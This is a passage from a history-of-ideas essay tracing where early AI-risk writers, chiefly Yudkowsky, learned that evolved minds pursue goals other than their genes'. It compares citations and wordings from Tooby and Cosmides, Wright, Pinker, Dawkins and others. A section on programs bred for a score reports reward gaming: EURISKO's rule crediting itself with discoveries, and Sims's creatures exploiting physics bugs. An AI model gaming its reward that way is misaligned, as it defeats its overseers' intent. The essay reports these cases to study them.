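1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/3,125

so a complete eye turns up once in 3,125 births.

Such genes therefore can't spread together when they all start out rare. Only one carrier of the lens gene in 625 has the other four genes, so the lens gene almost never helps its carrier, and selection barely favours it. If everyone already had the other four genes, every carrier of the lens gene would see properly, and the gene would spread until everyone had it. Complex organs therefore evolve one part at a time, each useful alongside parts that nearly everyone already has, and the whole species ends up with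 the finished organ.

Yudkowsky repeated the argument in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). In the draft on his website, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an adaptation that needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten. He says one robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He credits Tooby and Cosmides, and for the related point that selection uses up the variation it depends on, he cites a 1984 book by the philosopher Elliott Sober, as he had in 2002.

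The calculation exaggerates by assuming that four parts out of five are worth nothing. An eye without a lens can still tell light from dark, and Tooby and Cosmides describe eyes evolving from little more than a light-sensitive nerve ending. Someone with an incomplete set of genes would often get some benefit, so the genes would spread more easily than the calculation implies. The main parts would still end up nearly universal, because a gene that improves an organ in almost everyone who has it will tend to spread through the population.

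None of this concerns the goal gap, because the argument would apply equally to a species whose members thought only of spreading their genes. The mental machinery for doing so would be complicated, so by this argument every member would have it. Yudkowsky instead used the universality of complex adaptations in 2002 to support his view that AI researchers should study what separates a human from an amoeba rather than what makes one human slightly cleverer than another. In the later chapter he used it to help explain anthropomorphism, since people who share nearly all their mental machinery with everyone they meet will easily assume that a machine has it too.

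So Yudkowsky's citations of Tooby and Cosmides aren't always evidence of where he got the idea of a gap between genes' goals and people's goals, though they do show that he knew their chapter well. He called his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, his name for AI that reliably benefits people, and asked that links to *Creating Friendly AI* go there instead. Readers who followed the new links saw Tooby and Cosmides credited in the passage about robins, but didn't see the blob example.

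The 2012 chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* opens with the same warning as the earlier one. Its fifteen references include work by Tooby and Cosmides, work by Sober, and the anthropologist Donald Brown's *Human Universals*, but nothing by Wright, Pinker, Dennett or Ridley.

### Screwdrivers and taste buds

Yudkowsky returned to the goal gap itself in November 2007, when he was writing about evolution almost every day. GreaterWrong (2007), a mirror of the forum LessWrong, dates his post *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* to 11 November, about six weeks after the reading list. The title comes from a sentence in the 1992 chapter. He opens with the whole sentence, this time without mistakes, and repeats it twice in slightly shorter form, the last time as the closing line.

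Much of the post is about a screwdriver, an example that doesn't seem to come from Tooby and Cosmides. In the text on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky points out that a Phillips screwdriver won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, even though its purpose is to turn screws. Nobody expects it to, because the purpose was in the designer's mind, not in the screwdriver's atoms.

He then separates several things that people tend to confuse when they use the word "purpose." The screwdriver exists because a designer imagined it turning a screw. It has a certain shape. It also has effects, which may include slipping and cutting the user's hand. And it has whatever meaning people give it. For example, a murderer may buy it as a weapon and drop it, and a child may then pick it up and use it as a chisel. Of these, only the shape is in the screwdriver itself.

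The same questions have different answers for a taste bud. It had no designer, and exists because a long line of ancestors liked sugar, ate apples and had children. It is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make people want more of what they have just eaten. Today it may lead people to eat chocolate, gain weight, go on fewer dates and have fewer children, the reverse of the effect that produced it. The meaning of eating chocolate is up to the person eating it. Yudkowsky says he likes the taste and would be happy to redesign either the chocolate or his own biochemistry.

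He considers the claim, which many popular accounts would accept, that people today do what would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society. He thinks it isn't quite right, because people don't ask what would have spread their ancestors' genes either, and hunter-gatherers had no chocolate. In his view, taste buds just respond to food without any such reasoning.

The screwdriver illustrates well that a thing need not contain the purpose it was made for, but it can't establish that people don't contain theirs, because a screwdriver has no mind to represent a purpose. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did contain its designers' aim, because it scored each position and tried to raise that score. Whether a person is more like the screwdriver or Deep Blue depends on how selection works, so the post's argument also relies on Tooby and Cosmides.

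Deep Blue also suggests an objection to their sentence. The computer executed instructions and also tried to win, and these don't conflict because one describes how it played and the other why. Perhaps people likewise execute adaptations and also maximize the fitness they "expect", with expectations that suit an older world. But this description fits any behaviour at all. A couple using the pill, or someone who took a vow of celibacy, would be maximizing their expected fitness and getting it wrong. Deep Blue's score was a number inside the machine that changed with the position and altered its next move. Nothing in the couple tracks fitness and guides their choices in this way, and we can predict what they will do much better by saying that they want sex and don't want a baby just now.

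The LessWrong wiki entry *Adaptation Executors* later turned the sentence into a named concept, called it a central principle of evolutionary biology, and quoted it together with the sentence that follows it, which Wright had used.

### Williams and the cannibal beetles

Williams's influence is easiest to see in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from November 2007. Yudkowsky describes how serious biologists used to believe that predators such as foxes would limit their breeding so that the group didn't exhaust its prey and starve. But a fox that bred freely among restrained foxes would leave more young than they did, and the restraint would disappear.

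Yudkowsky begins the post by dating such beliefs to before 1966, when Williams argued against them in *Adaptation and Natural Selection*.

Selection among groups can work if somebody arranges it, as the biologist Michael Wade did in the laboratory in the 1970s. He bred many small populations of flour beetles, and in some lines he repeatedly chose the populations with the fewest adults to found the next ones. Yudkowsky reports that the adults took to eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, which kept the numbers down. A believer in group selection might have expected the beetles to lay fewer eggs instead. The biologists hadn't thought of cannibalism because a kind person wouldn't have chosen it.

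Williams had complained about colleagues who credited evolution with foresight or identified a trait's function by intuition. Yudkowsky turns this into a warning that people look for a solution they would like and then expect a mindless process to find it. That warning was useful to him in writing about AI, but it is separate from the idea that genes' goals differ from people's goals. Someone could learn from Williams never to trust a pleasant guess about evolution and still suppose that people secretly want as many descendants as possible.

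It is also hard to say how much of this Yudkowsky got directly from Williams, because Tooby and Cosmides repeatedly cite *Adaptation and Natural Selection* in their chapter, including for the "special design" test they use to recognize an adaptation, and many later biologists retold the story of group selection. The best evidence that Yudkowsky read the book itself is that he recommended it by name in October 2007.

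### What the citations leave open

Academic habit affects which sources a writer thinks worth citing. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization* and the *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter for scholarly collections, where an author who had learned something from a bestseller would normally look up the research behind it and cite that. Wright made this easy by naming Tooby and Cosmides where he discusses the goal gap. If Yudkowsky read *The Moral Animal* at fifteen or sixteen and *The Adapted Mind* a few years later, his bibliographies would look exactly as they do.

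The dates allow for this. He was writing about "inclusive fitness" and evolved emotions on the Extropians' list by the end of 1996, more than four years before he is known to have quoted the chapter. He doesn't say in his messages where he learned the vocabulary. He could have read the chapter, which had been in print for four years, or he could have read Wright or Dawkins.

His later formulation came from the 1992 chapter, which he credits for the phrase "adaptation-executer", the contrast with a fitness-maximizer and the argument about universal adaptations. A reader of Wright alone would have known that people don't chronically maximize their fitness, but not the rest.

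This evidence covers only one writer, though he did the most to bring the gap between genes' goals and people's goals into discussions of AI risk. Hall is the only other early writer whose reading on evolution is known in any detail. His bibliography includes both popular and technical works, but nothing by Tooby and Cosmides.

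## The case that AI writers got the idea from older books and from computing

Hall's bibliography includes Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, published in 1976, seventeen years before the earliest of the four authors' books. Its readers could learn that people's goals differ from their genes' goals without needing Wright, or Tooby and Cosmides. Dawkins leads up to the idea by comparing genes with people who program computers.

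### Genes as programmers

Dawkins compares genes to a chess programmer because they act too slowly to steer an animal from moment to moment. The programmer may not help the program during a game, and he cannot list the right reply to every position because there are far too many positions. Instead, roughly as a father teaches his son chess, he programs in how the pieces move and some general advice, and then the program plays on its own.

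Dawkins also retells *A for Andromeda*, a science-fiction story by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. Aliens two hundred light years away want to influence the Earth but can't travel there, so they broadcast instructions for building a computer. People build it, and it nearly takes over the world before the hero attacks it with an axe. The aliens can't intervene, since even the news that someone had built the machine would take two hundred years to reach them.

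Both comparisons show that a maker who has to act in advance gives up control of the details, but not that the thing it makes will have a different goal. The chess program tries to win, as its author hoped, and the alien computer works entirely for the aliens. For the goals to differ, the maker must also give its creation a goal other than the maker's own. A chess programmer might do this by having the program score a queen at nine points and a pawn at one. The program would then take an undefended queen even if doing so led to checkmate just beyond the moves it had searched.

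Dawkins raises this when he discusses learning. Genes can't foresee everything an animal will meet, but they can build one that repeats whatever leads to a sweet taste, an orgasm or a smiling child, and avoids whatever leads to pain or nausea. Such an animal can cope with situations that none of its ancestors met. But this relies on sweet things and sex continuing to be good for the genes, and Dawkins points out that it makes no allowance for saccharine, masturbation or an unnatural abundance of sugar. So the standard example of the gap between genes' goals and people's goals was in a popular paperback before Symons, Tooby or Cosmides had published anything on the subject.

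Dawkins goes further, describing genes as policy-makers and brains as executives that have taken over more and more of the policy-making as they evolved. He says this trend would end with genes giving the body a single instruction, to do whatever it thought best to keep them going, but that no species has got that far. This comes close to the strong version of the goal gap, seven years before the page by Irons that Tooby and Cosmides cite. The two claims differ slightly, because a mind could lack that single instruction and still have reproduction as one goal among many. Dawkins also only remarks on the idea, while Tooby and Cosmides argue for it.

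Computer scientists did read Dawkins. W. Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of processors, commented on him in Dawkins (1996), *A Survival Machine*. Hillis said that selfish genes and memes "make me think differently", and that he spent a lot of time arguing with people who had read too much into these ideas.

### Drexler, Moravec and Minsky

Three books from the late 1980s brought evolution into speculation about future machines, and their authors knew one another's work. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which made nanotechnology famous, has a foreword by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Moravec (1986), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed it in Technology Review that October. An idea's appearance in all three books is therefore weaker evidence that it was widespread than it would be if the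 three had written independently.

Drexler explains evolution early in the book, using Dawkins's vocabulary of replicators and memes, because he expects engineers to build tiny machines that copy themselves. He stresses the dangers that such machines might spread out of control and that governments might use them as weapons. Neither danger requires a machine to have goals its makers didn't intend. In a talk published on his own site, Self-Aware Systems (2007), Omohundro drew on Drexler for an estimate of computing power. Drexler had designed a mechanical computer 400 nanometres across that would run on 60 nanowatts, and Omohundro calculated that a kilowatt could power ten billion of them.

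A less famous paper, Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988), comes closer. Its aim was to use evolution to produce programs better than any that people could design. It asks readers to imagine a box with some living thing inside and a window for passing in problems and rewards. A box of algae and fish will solve a few problems, such as turning light into chemical energy, but "will typically pay little attention to the reward". The fish pursue their own goals, some of which happen to be useful to whoever is outside.

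Miller and Drexler were mainly interested in what behavior evolves under a given set of rules, and they began with a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Programs met in pairs and chose on each move whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators got 3 points each, and two cheats got 1 each. When a cheat met a cooperator, the cheat got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Over 200 moves, a program that always cheats earns 1,000 points against one that always cooperates but only 200 against another cheat, while two cooperators earn 600 each. In their simulation, cheats therefore multiplied until they ran out of victims. Then Tit for Tat, a program that cooperates first and afterwards copies its opponent's last move, drove them to extinction.

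This teaches people to look at what the rules reward rather than what their author hoped for, but it leaves out what the players want. Miller and Drexler acknowledge this, adding only that people naturally picture the players as wanting to survive. Tooby and Cosmides would have called that assumption a mistake.

Moravec thought much more about the conflict between people and genes. His *Mind Children* (1988) describes a "genetic takeover" in which human culture, after long depending on human bodies, passes to robots that can maintain and improve themselves. Human DNA, he writes, will then be "out of a job". Moravec took the phrase "genetic takeover" from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that life began in clay crystals and that organic molecules, which the crystals helped to make, later replaced them.

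Moravec explicitly describes a conflict of interest between genes and minds. When somebody dies, their genes usually survive in children and relatives, and the genes probably benefit from being reshuffled into new bodies. For the mind, "our other half", the process is devastating because so much of what the person has learned dies too. Selection gave people a strong wish to stay alive, but no reason to be consoled by having grandchildren. This is an example of the gap between genes' goals and people's goals, though Moravec uses it to argue that minds should move into more durable machines. He doesn't say that people pursue stand-ins for reproduction.

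Near the end of the book he credits Dawkins for the image of evolution as a blind watchmaker, and says that people, having acquired partial sight, "can choose goals for ourselves". This raises the question of whether robots could likewise take up goals of their own, but he accepts that they might displace humanity and doesn't mind. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, he invites readers to imagine a wonderful future "rather than warning us of takeover by robots". In a 1995 interview with Wired, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he called robots "a continuation of us", no more our extinction than children are the extinction of their parents.

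Comparing robots to children obscures a difficulty. Children inherit most of their emotional equipment from their parents without anyone specifying it, whereas a robot gets only what somebody builds or trains into it. Moravec assumed that robots would carry on something their makers cared about, an assumption that later writers on AI risk would dispute.

Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes the mind as many simple agents, none of them intelligent by itself. To give an artificial animal motives, he says, an engineer would list its needs, such as food, water and warmth, and give each need a specialist that tries to take control when the need is pressing. This is close to what Tooby and Cosmides say about evolved mechanisms, except that the designer is an engineer rather than natural selection. Minsky also thinks it's good that people can't give themselves the pleasure of success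 at will, because then they wouldn't bother to succeed at anything.

So Minsky had seen that a creature may care about the reward and not the achievement it is supposed to mark. The idea of the goal gap goes one step further, adding that the achievement was never the creature's goal, only a condition under which its ancestors left descendants. In a later article for Scientific American, Minsky wrote that our genetic systems were not designed for very long-term maintenance. Like Moravec, he was interested in replacing bodies that wear out.

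### Programs bred for a score

AI researchers could also have met the problem in their own laboratories. EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that Yudkowsky later praised as a neglected achievement, is an early case. Lenat (1983) reported using it in eight areas, including naval fleet design, elementary number theory and the discovery of new rules of thumb for its own use. The program scored each rule's worth and raised the score of rules that had helped to find something valuable. One rule soon rose almost to the top, and Lenat couldn't see what was good about it. The rule was looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Miller and Drexler evidently thought this typical, since they list "self-rewarding" as the kind of rule that EURISKO tends to end up with.

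Yudkowsky knew of EURISKO by 29 December 1996, when he told the Extropians' list that practically any popular account of AI covered it, but that he hadn't been able to find the internal details. He was answering a member who hoped the program might contain a shortcut to creativity. He described how it invents rules of thumb and checks which worked best, but did not mention cheating.

The best-documented case from the 1990s is the work of Karl Sims, who evolved animated creatures on one of Hillis's Connection Machines. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims built each creature's body from jointed blocks and gave it a small network of sensors and artificial nerves that drove its joints. A set of instructions served as the creature's genes and specified both the body and the network. The computer placed each creature in a world with simulated physics and scored it, for example on how far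 it swam or walked in a fixed time. It kept the best scorers, replaced the rest with creatures built from altered or combined copies of the best scorers' instructions, and repeated the process for many generations.

Many of the creatures looked like animals. Some paddled like tadpoles, and others crawled or hopped. But the score measured distance, which creatures could also cover in other ways.

| What Sims rewarded | What sometimes evolved | What he did about it |
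|---|---|---|
| Distance covered on land | Tall bodies that got their speed by falling over | Let each body settle to the ground before the scoring began |
| Distance covered | Bodies that hit themselves with their own paddles and moved because of an error in the simulated physics | Corrected the physics |
| Control of a cube, in a contest between two creatures | Very tall bodies that fell on the cube before the opponent arrived | Made taller creatures start further back |

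Sims concluded that any such errors "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Langdon quotes that sentence in the paper's entry in the genetic programming bibliography he maintains. Sims shows the failures on his website, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, as bloopers with "unexpected methods of cheating".

Sims wanted creatures that walked, but his score also rewarded bodies that fell over. The creatures had no motive to cheat, since nothing in them represented distance or Sims's wishes. The mismatch was between what he wanted and what he measured. Natural selection has no such mismatch, because there is no designer who wanted something else. In people, the mismatch is between what selection favored, which was copies of genes, and what the resulting minds care about, such as sugar and sex.

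Sims's creatures would show this other gap too if someone changed their world after breeding them. A creature that had evolved to move by hitting itself would keep doing so in a world with correct physics and get nowhere, much as people's tongues still respond to sweetness when it comes from a factory. The paper doesn't discuss this, since Sims was interested in breeding better creatures and bred new ones instead.

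Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, thought that few readers of their journal could be unaware of Sims's work. But those readers studied artificial life, and nothing so far connects Sims's creatures with the early writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky's example of the same thing, Wade's flour beetles, came from biology.

Programming teaches a similar lesson without reference to evolution. Anyone who has written a program has seen it follow its instructions and not do what the author meant. This probably made programmers quick to accept that something people make needn't serve its maker's purpose. It can't explain why writers on AI risk illustrated the point with contraception and sweet foods.

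### What Yudkowsky read as a boy

Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians' list that he had read Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* when he was ten or eleven, and had even understood it. The book is a cheerful account of scientists with outlandish plans, in which Drexler and Moravec both appear. Yudkowsky called it his first real introduction to the idea that technology could transform life in the here and now. He had already been reading science fiction for three or four years, and gave the moral of his story as "It all starts with 'Space Cadet'", referring to a Robert Heinlein novel for children.

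He is also said to have named *Engines of Creation* as one of the books that made him a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits. Since he was born in 1979, he must have read Regis by about 1991, about three years before *The Moral Animal* appeared. The older books are therefore the most likely source of his interest in the future of intelligent machines.

The older books are weak candidates for the source of the idea that genes and people have different goals. Drexler writes about replicators and Regis about people like Drexler, and someone could read both without noticing the difference in goals. Dawkins states it plainly in *The Selfish Gene*, but that book isn't on Yudkowsky's 2007 list, and no early message has turned up in which Yudkowsky says he learned the idea there. He could easily have read the book, as many bright teenagers did. If so, his 1996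 remark that love and honour evolved to maximize our own inclusive fitness would be a little surprising, because in it he ignores what Dawkins says about saccharine.

The case is stronger for Hall, who listed *The Selfish Gene* among his sources. But he also listed Pinker's and Dennett's books, and his essay doesn't show which one he got the idea from.

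## Which wordings from the four books reappear in early AI-risk writing

Reading lists show which books a writer could have learned from, but his wording sometimes shows more, because people tend to reuse examples and phrases from books they have read, often without noticing. However, the four authors drew on the same research and often chose the same illustrations, so most resemblances between their books and early writing on AI risk would exist even if no AI writer had read any of them.

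### How much a match is worth

Matches fall into four grades, from strongest to weakest:

- Quotation with credit: the later writer repeats the book's words and names the book.
- Close wording without credit: the later writer uses much the same words and doesn't say where they came from.
- Shared example: both writers use the same case, such as sugar, but describe it differently.
- Shared idea only: both make the same point with different words and examples.

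A credited quotation shows that the writer had seen the passage, or a copy of it, by the time he quoted it. He may still have learned the idea elsewhere years earlier.

A shared example is stronger evidence that a writer had read a particular book when few other writers would use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 in 100 writers who have read Pinker would illustrate the goal gap with sugar, and that 50 in 100 who haven't read him would too. Finding sugar in a text would then multiply the odds that its author had read Pinker by only 60/50, or 1.2. If 5 in 100 of Wright's readers would mention some obscure experiment he describes, but only 1 in 1,000 other writers would, finding that experiment in a text would multiply the odds that its author had read Wright by 50.

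Even close wording may come from an earlier text that both writers knew. Pinker quotes the novelist Samuel Butler's quip that a hen is an egg's way of making another egg. Dennett adapted it to say that a scholar is a library's way of making another library, and Hall repeated Dennett's version in 2000. Biologists have quoted Butler for generations, so repeating the hen line would not have shown what Hall had read. His use of the library version points to Dennett, but not to *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* in particular, because Dennett had already used the joke in *Consciousness Explained* (1991).

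Two writers can also have the same idea independently. Yudkowsky argued in 1996 that a superintelligent being need not care about survival, a year before Pinker published much the same remark about robots. A shared idea is very weak evidence of borrowing unless something else connects the texts.

### Wright's paragraph on grief

Yudkowsky's clearest borrowing from any of the four books dates from February 2009. His *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, on Read the Sequences, begins with a full paragraph about how parents grieve, which a footnote credits to *The Moral Animal* without a page number. He had slightly misquoted Tooby and Cosmides in 2001, so a word or two of the paragraph may differ from the printed book.

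Wright describes a 1989 Canadian study in which adults imagined the deaths of children of various ages and judged which would cause a parent the greatest sense of loss. The expected grief grew with the child's age until just before adolescence, then fell. The researchers found that this curve matched the way reproductive potential changes with age fairly well for Canadians and nearly perfectly for the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa. Wright says the pattern was almost exactly what a Darwinian would predict from conditions in the ancestral environment.

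Yudkowsky adds that the correlation was 0.64 with the Canadian curve and 0.92 with the !Kung one, and that there were 221 raters. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two curves, plotted against each other, give points exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean that the points show no linear trend. He thought 0.92 was the highest correlation he had seen in any evolutionary psychology experiment.

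### What the researchers measured

Crawford, Salter and Jang (1989), in *Human Grief*, measured expected grief with a method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone devised in the 1920s for things that have no natural unit. It uses comparisons, because people can say which of two deaths would be worse but are poor at putting a number on the grief. According to a reader of Yudkowsky's post who went through the paper, the raters imagined that two sons or two daughters of different ages had died in a car accident, and chose the one whose death would cause the parent more grief.

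Thurstone's method turns such choices into distances. If raters split evenly between a child of two and a child of six, the two ages get the same score. If 69 per cent choose the six-year-old, that age scores about half a unit higher, and if 84 per cent do, about one unit higher. Repeating this for every pair of ages places them all on a single scale. Crawford and his colleagues also varied how many reproductive years the parents had left.

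They then compared the scores with reproductive value, which is roughly the number of children someone of a given age can still expect to have. It rises during childhood because a newborn may die before growing up. Suppose that half the girls in a foraging people die before they are fifteen, and that those who survive have five children each on average. A newborn girl can expect 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 children, but a girl of fifteen can expect 5. A woman of thirty who has already had three can expect two more. (The full calculation also allows for population growth.)

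In a rich country, almost every child survives. If 99 in 100 girls reach fifteen and then have 1.7 children each, a newborn girl can expect 1.68 children and a fifteen-year-old 1.7. Reproductive value is therefore nearly flat until women start having children, and then it falls. So if raters expect much more grief for a ten-year-old than for a baby, their ratings will fit the foragers' curve better. Crawford and colleagues found that the ratings followed the reproductive value of !Kung women more closely than that of British Columbians, and followed reproductive value more closely than age.

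### Why the number of ages matters

Yudkowsky treats a correlation of 0.92 with 221 raters as pretty strong evidence. But the raters' choices produce one grief score for each age, whether there were 221 raters or the 436 that the reader reported from the paper. The reader listed ten ages: one day and 1, 2, 6, 10, 13, 17, 20, 30 and 50 years. If he was right, each correlation is calculated from ten pairs of numbers.

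A standard calculation would put the true correlation for the !Kung curve between about 0.90 and 0.94 with 221 independent points, but between about 0.69 and 0.98 with ten. For the Canadian curve, where the correlation was 0.64, ten points give a range from about 0.02 to 0.91. The two ten-point ranges overlap a good deal, so the evidence that the !Kung curve fits better is much weaker than the study's figures suggest.

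Ten points may even overstate the evidence, because neighbouring ages are so alike. A child of one and a child of two have almost the same reproductive value, and raters probably expect almost the same grief for them. Any two smooth curves that rise in childhood and fall by the age of fifty will correlate highly, whatever produced them. In 2020 a critic of the paper made this point about autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring values in a series to resemble each other. The Canadian curve is also smooth but fits worse, so the result isn't meaningless, but the difference in fit probably comes mostly from the first few ages.

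The reader who listed the ages first thought that chance might have a large effect on so few points, but he withdrew this objection when he saw how the researchers had worked. The method gives stable scores, and the !Kung figures come from Nancy Howell's demographic study of a whole population, so repeating the study with the same peoples and ages should give nearly the same correlation. He still thought that the choice of peoples might explain part of the correlation. Another reader doubted that the !Kung were a good model of ancestral foragers, since cattle farmers had pushed them off better land. Yudkowsky had already asked whether the !Kung were typical.

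The 2020 critic also objected that reproductive value leaves out parenting. Grief, or the dread of it, could help a parent's genes by making the parent more careful, and a parent's care makes far more difference to a baby than to a healthy twenty-year-old. Selection should therefore have made the feeling depend partly on how much the child needs its parents. A simpler explanation for the rise is that raters may have considered that parents have known a ten-year-old for ten years and a newborn for a day.

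Yudkowsky admitted one weakness in the study, that its raters were adults in general imagining what a parent would feel. The researchers could have asked real parents with children of particular ages, but he supposed that this would have cost more or meant fewer subjects. He didn't count it as a weakness that the study measured imagined grief instead of grief after real deaths. He argued that imagined grief is what matters for selection, because the thought of losing a child makes a parent protect it, while grief after the death can't save it.

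### What Yudkowsky concluded from the study

Yudkowsky was mainly interested in what parents want. Canadian parents seem to grieve according to reproductive prospects that disappeared long ago. If they grieved because they were keeping track, even unconsciously, of how many grandchildren they had lost, their grief would match children's prospects in Canada today. He concluded that grief is an adaptation that now exists in the mind with no connection to the selection that produced it. Parents care about their children for the children's own sake, and selection explains only why minds like that exist.

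Robin Hanson, the economist on whose blog Yudkowsky was then writing, accepted that the experiment is evidence against the idea that parents cleverly calculate a child's reproductive value. But he pointed out that caring for children for their own sake isn't the only alternative, since parents might respond to things that bear on reproductive value, such as a child's health or prospects in life, without calculating it. Yudkowsky agreed that they might, and said he was arguing against the idea of a hidden motive with reproductive value as its object.

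Another reader thought the Canadians were calculating reproductive value, but with arithmetic suited to foragers. A possible test is to ask how parents feel about the death of a child they know to be sterile, whose reproductive value is zero by any arithmetic. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be very disturbed to learn that such parents generally feel no grief. If they grieve as much as other parents, then any calculation their minds perform leaves out the most relevant fact, and it's hard to see how they could be calculating reproductive value.

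The paragraph is conclusive evidence only that Yudkowsky had Wright's words by February 2009. When a reader of an earlier post that month asked whether the study was real, Yudkowsky gave the reference from his notes and said he had read only a summary of the paper. His notes gave the third author's name as Lang instead of Jang. If the bibliography of *The Moral Animal* has the same error, he almost certainly copied it from there, since two people rarely make the same mistake independently.

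The paragraph is much weaker evidence about where he learned that genes' goals differ from people's goals. He had already explained that difference in 2001, drawing on Tooby and Cosmides, and the post on grief has nothing to do with machines.

### The puppeteer

In the same earlier post of February 2009, Yudkowsky said that the grief result didn't disturb him, but that more than a decade before he would have seen it as selection "puppeteering" human emotions, and as a reason for cynicism. That dates his cynical view to before February 1999, when he was at most nineteen.

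The puppet image is Wright's. His sentence about puppets, as quoted in the quotation collection QuoteProject, begins with the "often unconscious nature of genetic control". A teenager who took this literally would have formed the view that Yudkowsky says he used to hold. The word "puppet" appears in a comment on an experiment that Yudkowsky probably knew from Wright's book.

Still, the match is only one word, and other writers had used the image. By 1997 Pinker was denying that natural selection is a puppet master, which suggests that some people thought it was. Yudkowsky could have picked up the image from Pinker, or from people who had read neither Pinker nor Wright. He also doesn't say that he knew the grief study in the 1990s, only how he would have reacted to it. The match counts as close wording without credit. Of his known remarks, it best fits the theory that he first learned the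 subject from Wright.

### The line between evolution and the mind

Yudkowsky wrote the earlier post to defend a sharp distinction, which he called the evolutionary-cognitive boundary, between what happened in evolutionary history and what a brain works out for itself. His example is a manager who is rude to subordinates, supposedly to signal high status. This could mean that the manager consciously or unconsciously expects the rudeness to impress people, or that rudeness once impressed people, so selection built minds that are rude in certain circumstances.

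The two explanations predict different behavior. A manager who is rude to impress people will direct his rudeness at those he most wants to impress, in whatever style impresses them in his culture. If his rudeness is an old adaptation, he may be just as rude when he posts anonymously on the internet, where he has no reputation to gain, or even ruder, because nothing restrains him there.

One reader explained the distinction with arithmetic. If someone keeps asking you for the sum of 2 and 3, you can build a device that always shows 5, or you can build a calculator. Both give the right answer to that question, but only the calculator can also add 11 and 7. Evolution left us with answers computed long ago, while a brain can compute new ones when circumstances change.

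Pinker's line that genes are "a play within a play", and not the players' inner monologue, makes the same distinction. Pinker and Yudkowsky both use it to answer cynicism about people's motives. Pinker argues that altruism that serves one's genes need not be hypocrisy. Yudkowsky says that conscious or subconscious schemes can spoil his day, but natural selection can't. He jokes that a cynic who ignored the distinction might as well accuse a supermarket cashier of seeing the groceries correctly only to maximize inclusive fitness. Tooby and Cosmides cared more about research method than about cynicism, so Yudkowsky's tone here is closer to Pinker's than to theirs.

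Pinker and Yudkowsky use different words, however. Both deny that a motive concerning genes lies hidden in the mind, "conscious or unconscious" in Pinker and "conscious or subconscious" in Yudkowsky, but almost anyone would put it that way. Yudkowsky's phrase about caring for children for their own sake is closer to Fodor, who used the same thought against Pinker in 1998. Pinker and Yudkowsky therefore share only the idea, and both could have got it from Tooby and Cosmides.

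Yudkowsky also went further than Pinker by insisting that the line between genes' goals and people's goals is sharp, and some readers disagreed. One gave the example of a fear of heights, which people acquire easily, presumably because of selection, but which also changes with what they believe about a particular cliff and whether they have been hurt in a fall. She asked how anyone could say which part belongs to evolution and which to the person. Yudkowsky answered that human minds and evolution are both messy, but in separate ways. He is right that the two processes are separate, since selection finished acting on a person's genes before the person was born. His answer is less helpful for sorting out a particular feeling, because both processes have usually contributed to it.

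### Sugar, contraception and hunter-gatherers

The closest uncredited match in wording is a sentence about hunter-gatherers. In the passage Wax chose as her epigraph, Wright says that our feelings were designed to propagate our genes "in a small hunter-gatherer population". In his November 2007 post on adaptation-executers, reproduced on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky considers the statement that people today do what would have propagated their genes "in a hunter-gatherer society". He had recommended Wright's book about six weeks earlier.

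Yudkowsky puts the statement in quotation marks, as something one could "sort-of-say", and then corrects it. He may have been recalling Wright's sentence or summarizing how popular writers talk. The words are ordinary ones for the subject, and anyone summing it up in one sentence might arrive at them. Pinker's version, which mentions acts that tended to propagate genes in the ancient environment, is nearly as close to Yudkowsky's wording as Wright's is. Yudkowsky's correction doesn't really apply to Wright, who was writing about what selection designed our feelings to do, while Yudkowsky's sentence is about what people do.

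Yudkowsky's food example resembles Pinker's. Pinker imagines a time before there was "a sugar bowl, saltshaker, and butter dish on every table", when nobody could get too much sweet, salty or fatty food. Yudkowsky writes that a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. Both use the same three ingredients, but any doctor would name those three, and Dawkins had written about sugar in 1976 and Tooby and Cosmides about salt in 1992.

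The rest of Yudkowsky's account doesn't come from Pinker's article. He points out that leaves and nuts supplied our ancestors with vitamins and minerals that bread lacks, and that our taste buds don't detect this. He says that nobody who aimed to maximize genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless starving. His word for ice cream, "superstimulus", comes from the study of animal behaviour. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that an artificial object can provoke an animal more strongly than the natural one. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck at a parent's bill to get food, but they pecked even more at a thin red stick with white bands. Yudkowsky's footnote credits only Tooby and Cosmides.

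Yudkowsky's post doesn't mention contraception or sperm banks, two of Pinker's best examples against the idea that people try to spread their genes. Contraception is central to another of his posts from the same month, *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he asks why selection, which rewards only reproduction, produced brains that invented condoms.

He answers that selection could not give animals the goal itself, so it gave them many smaller ones. An ancestor didn't need to work out that sugar in autumn becomes fat, that fat keeps you alive through the winter, and that surviving lets you find a mate in spring. It was enough that apples tasted good and that the ancestor could work out how to reach them. When people became clever enough to plan far ahead, they planned how to get the things they already wanted. Condoms then let them have sex without children, which didn't conflict with any of their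 desires.

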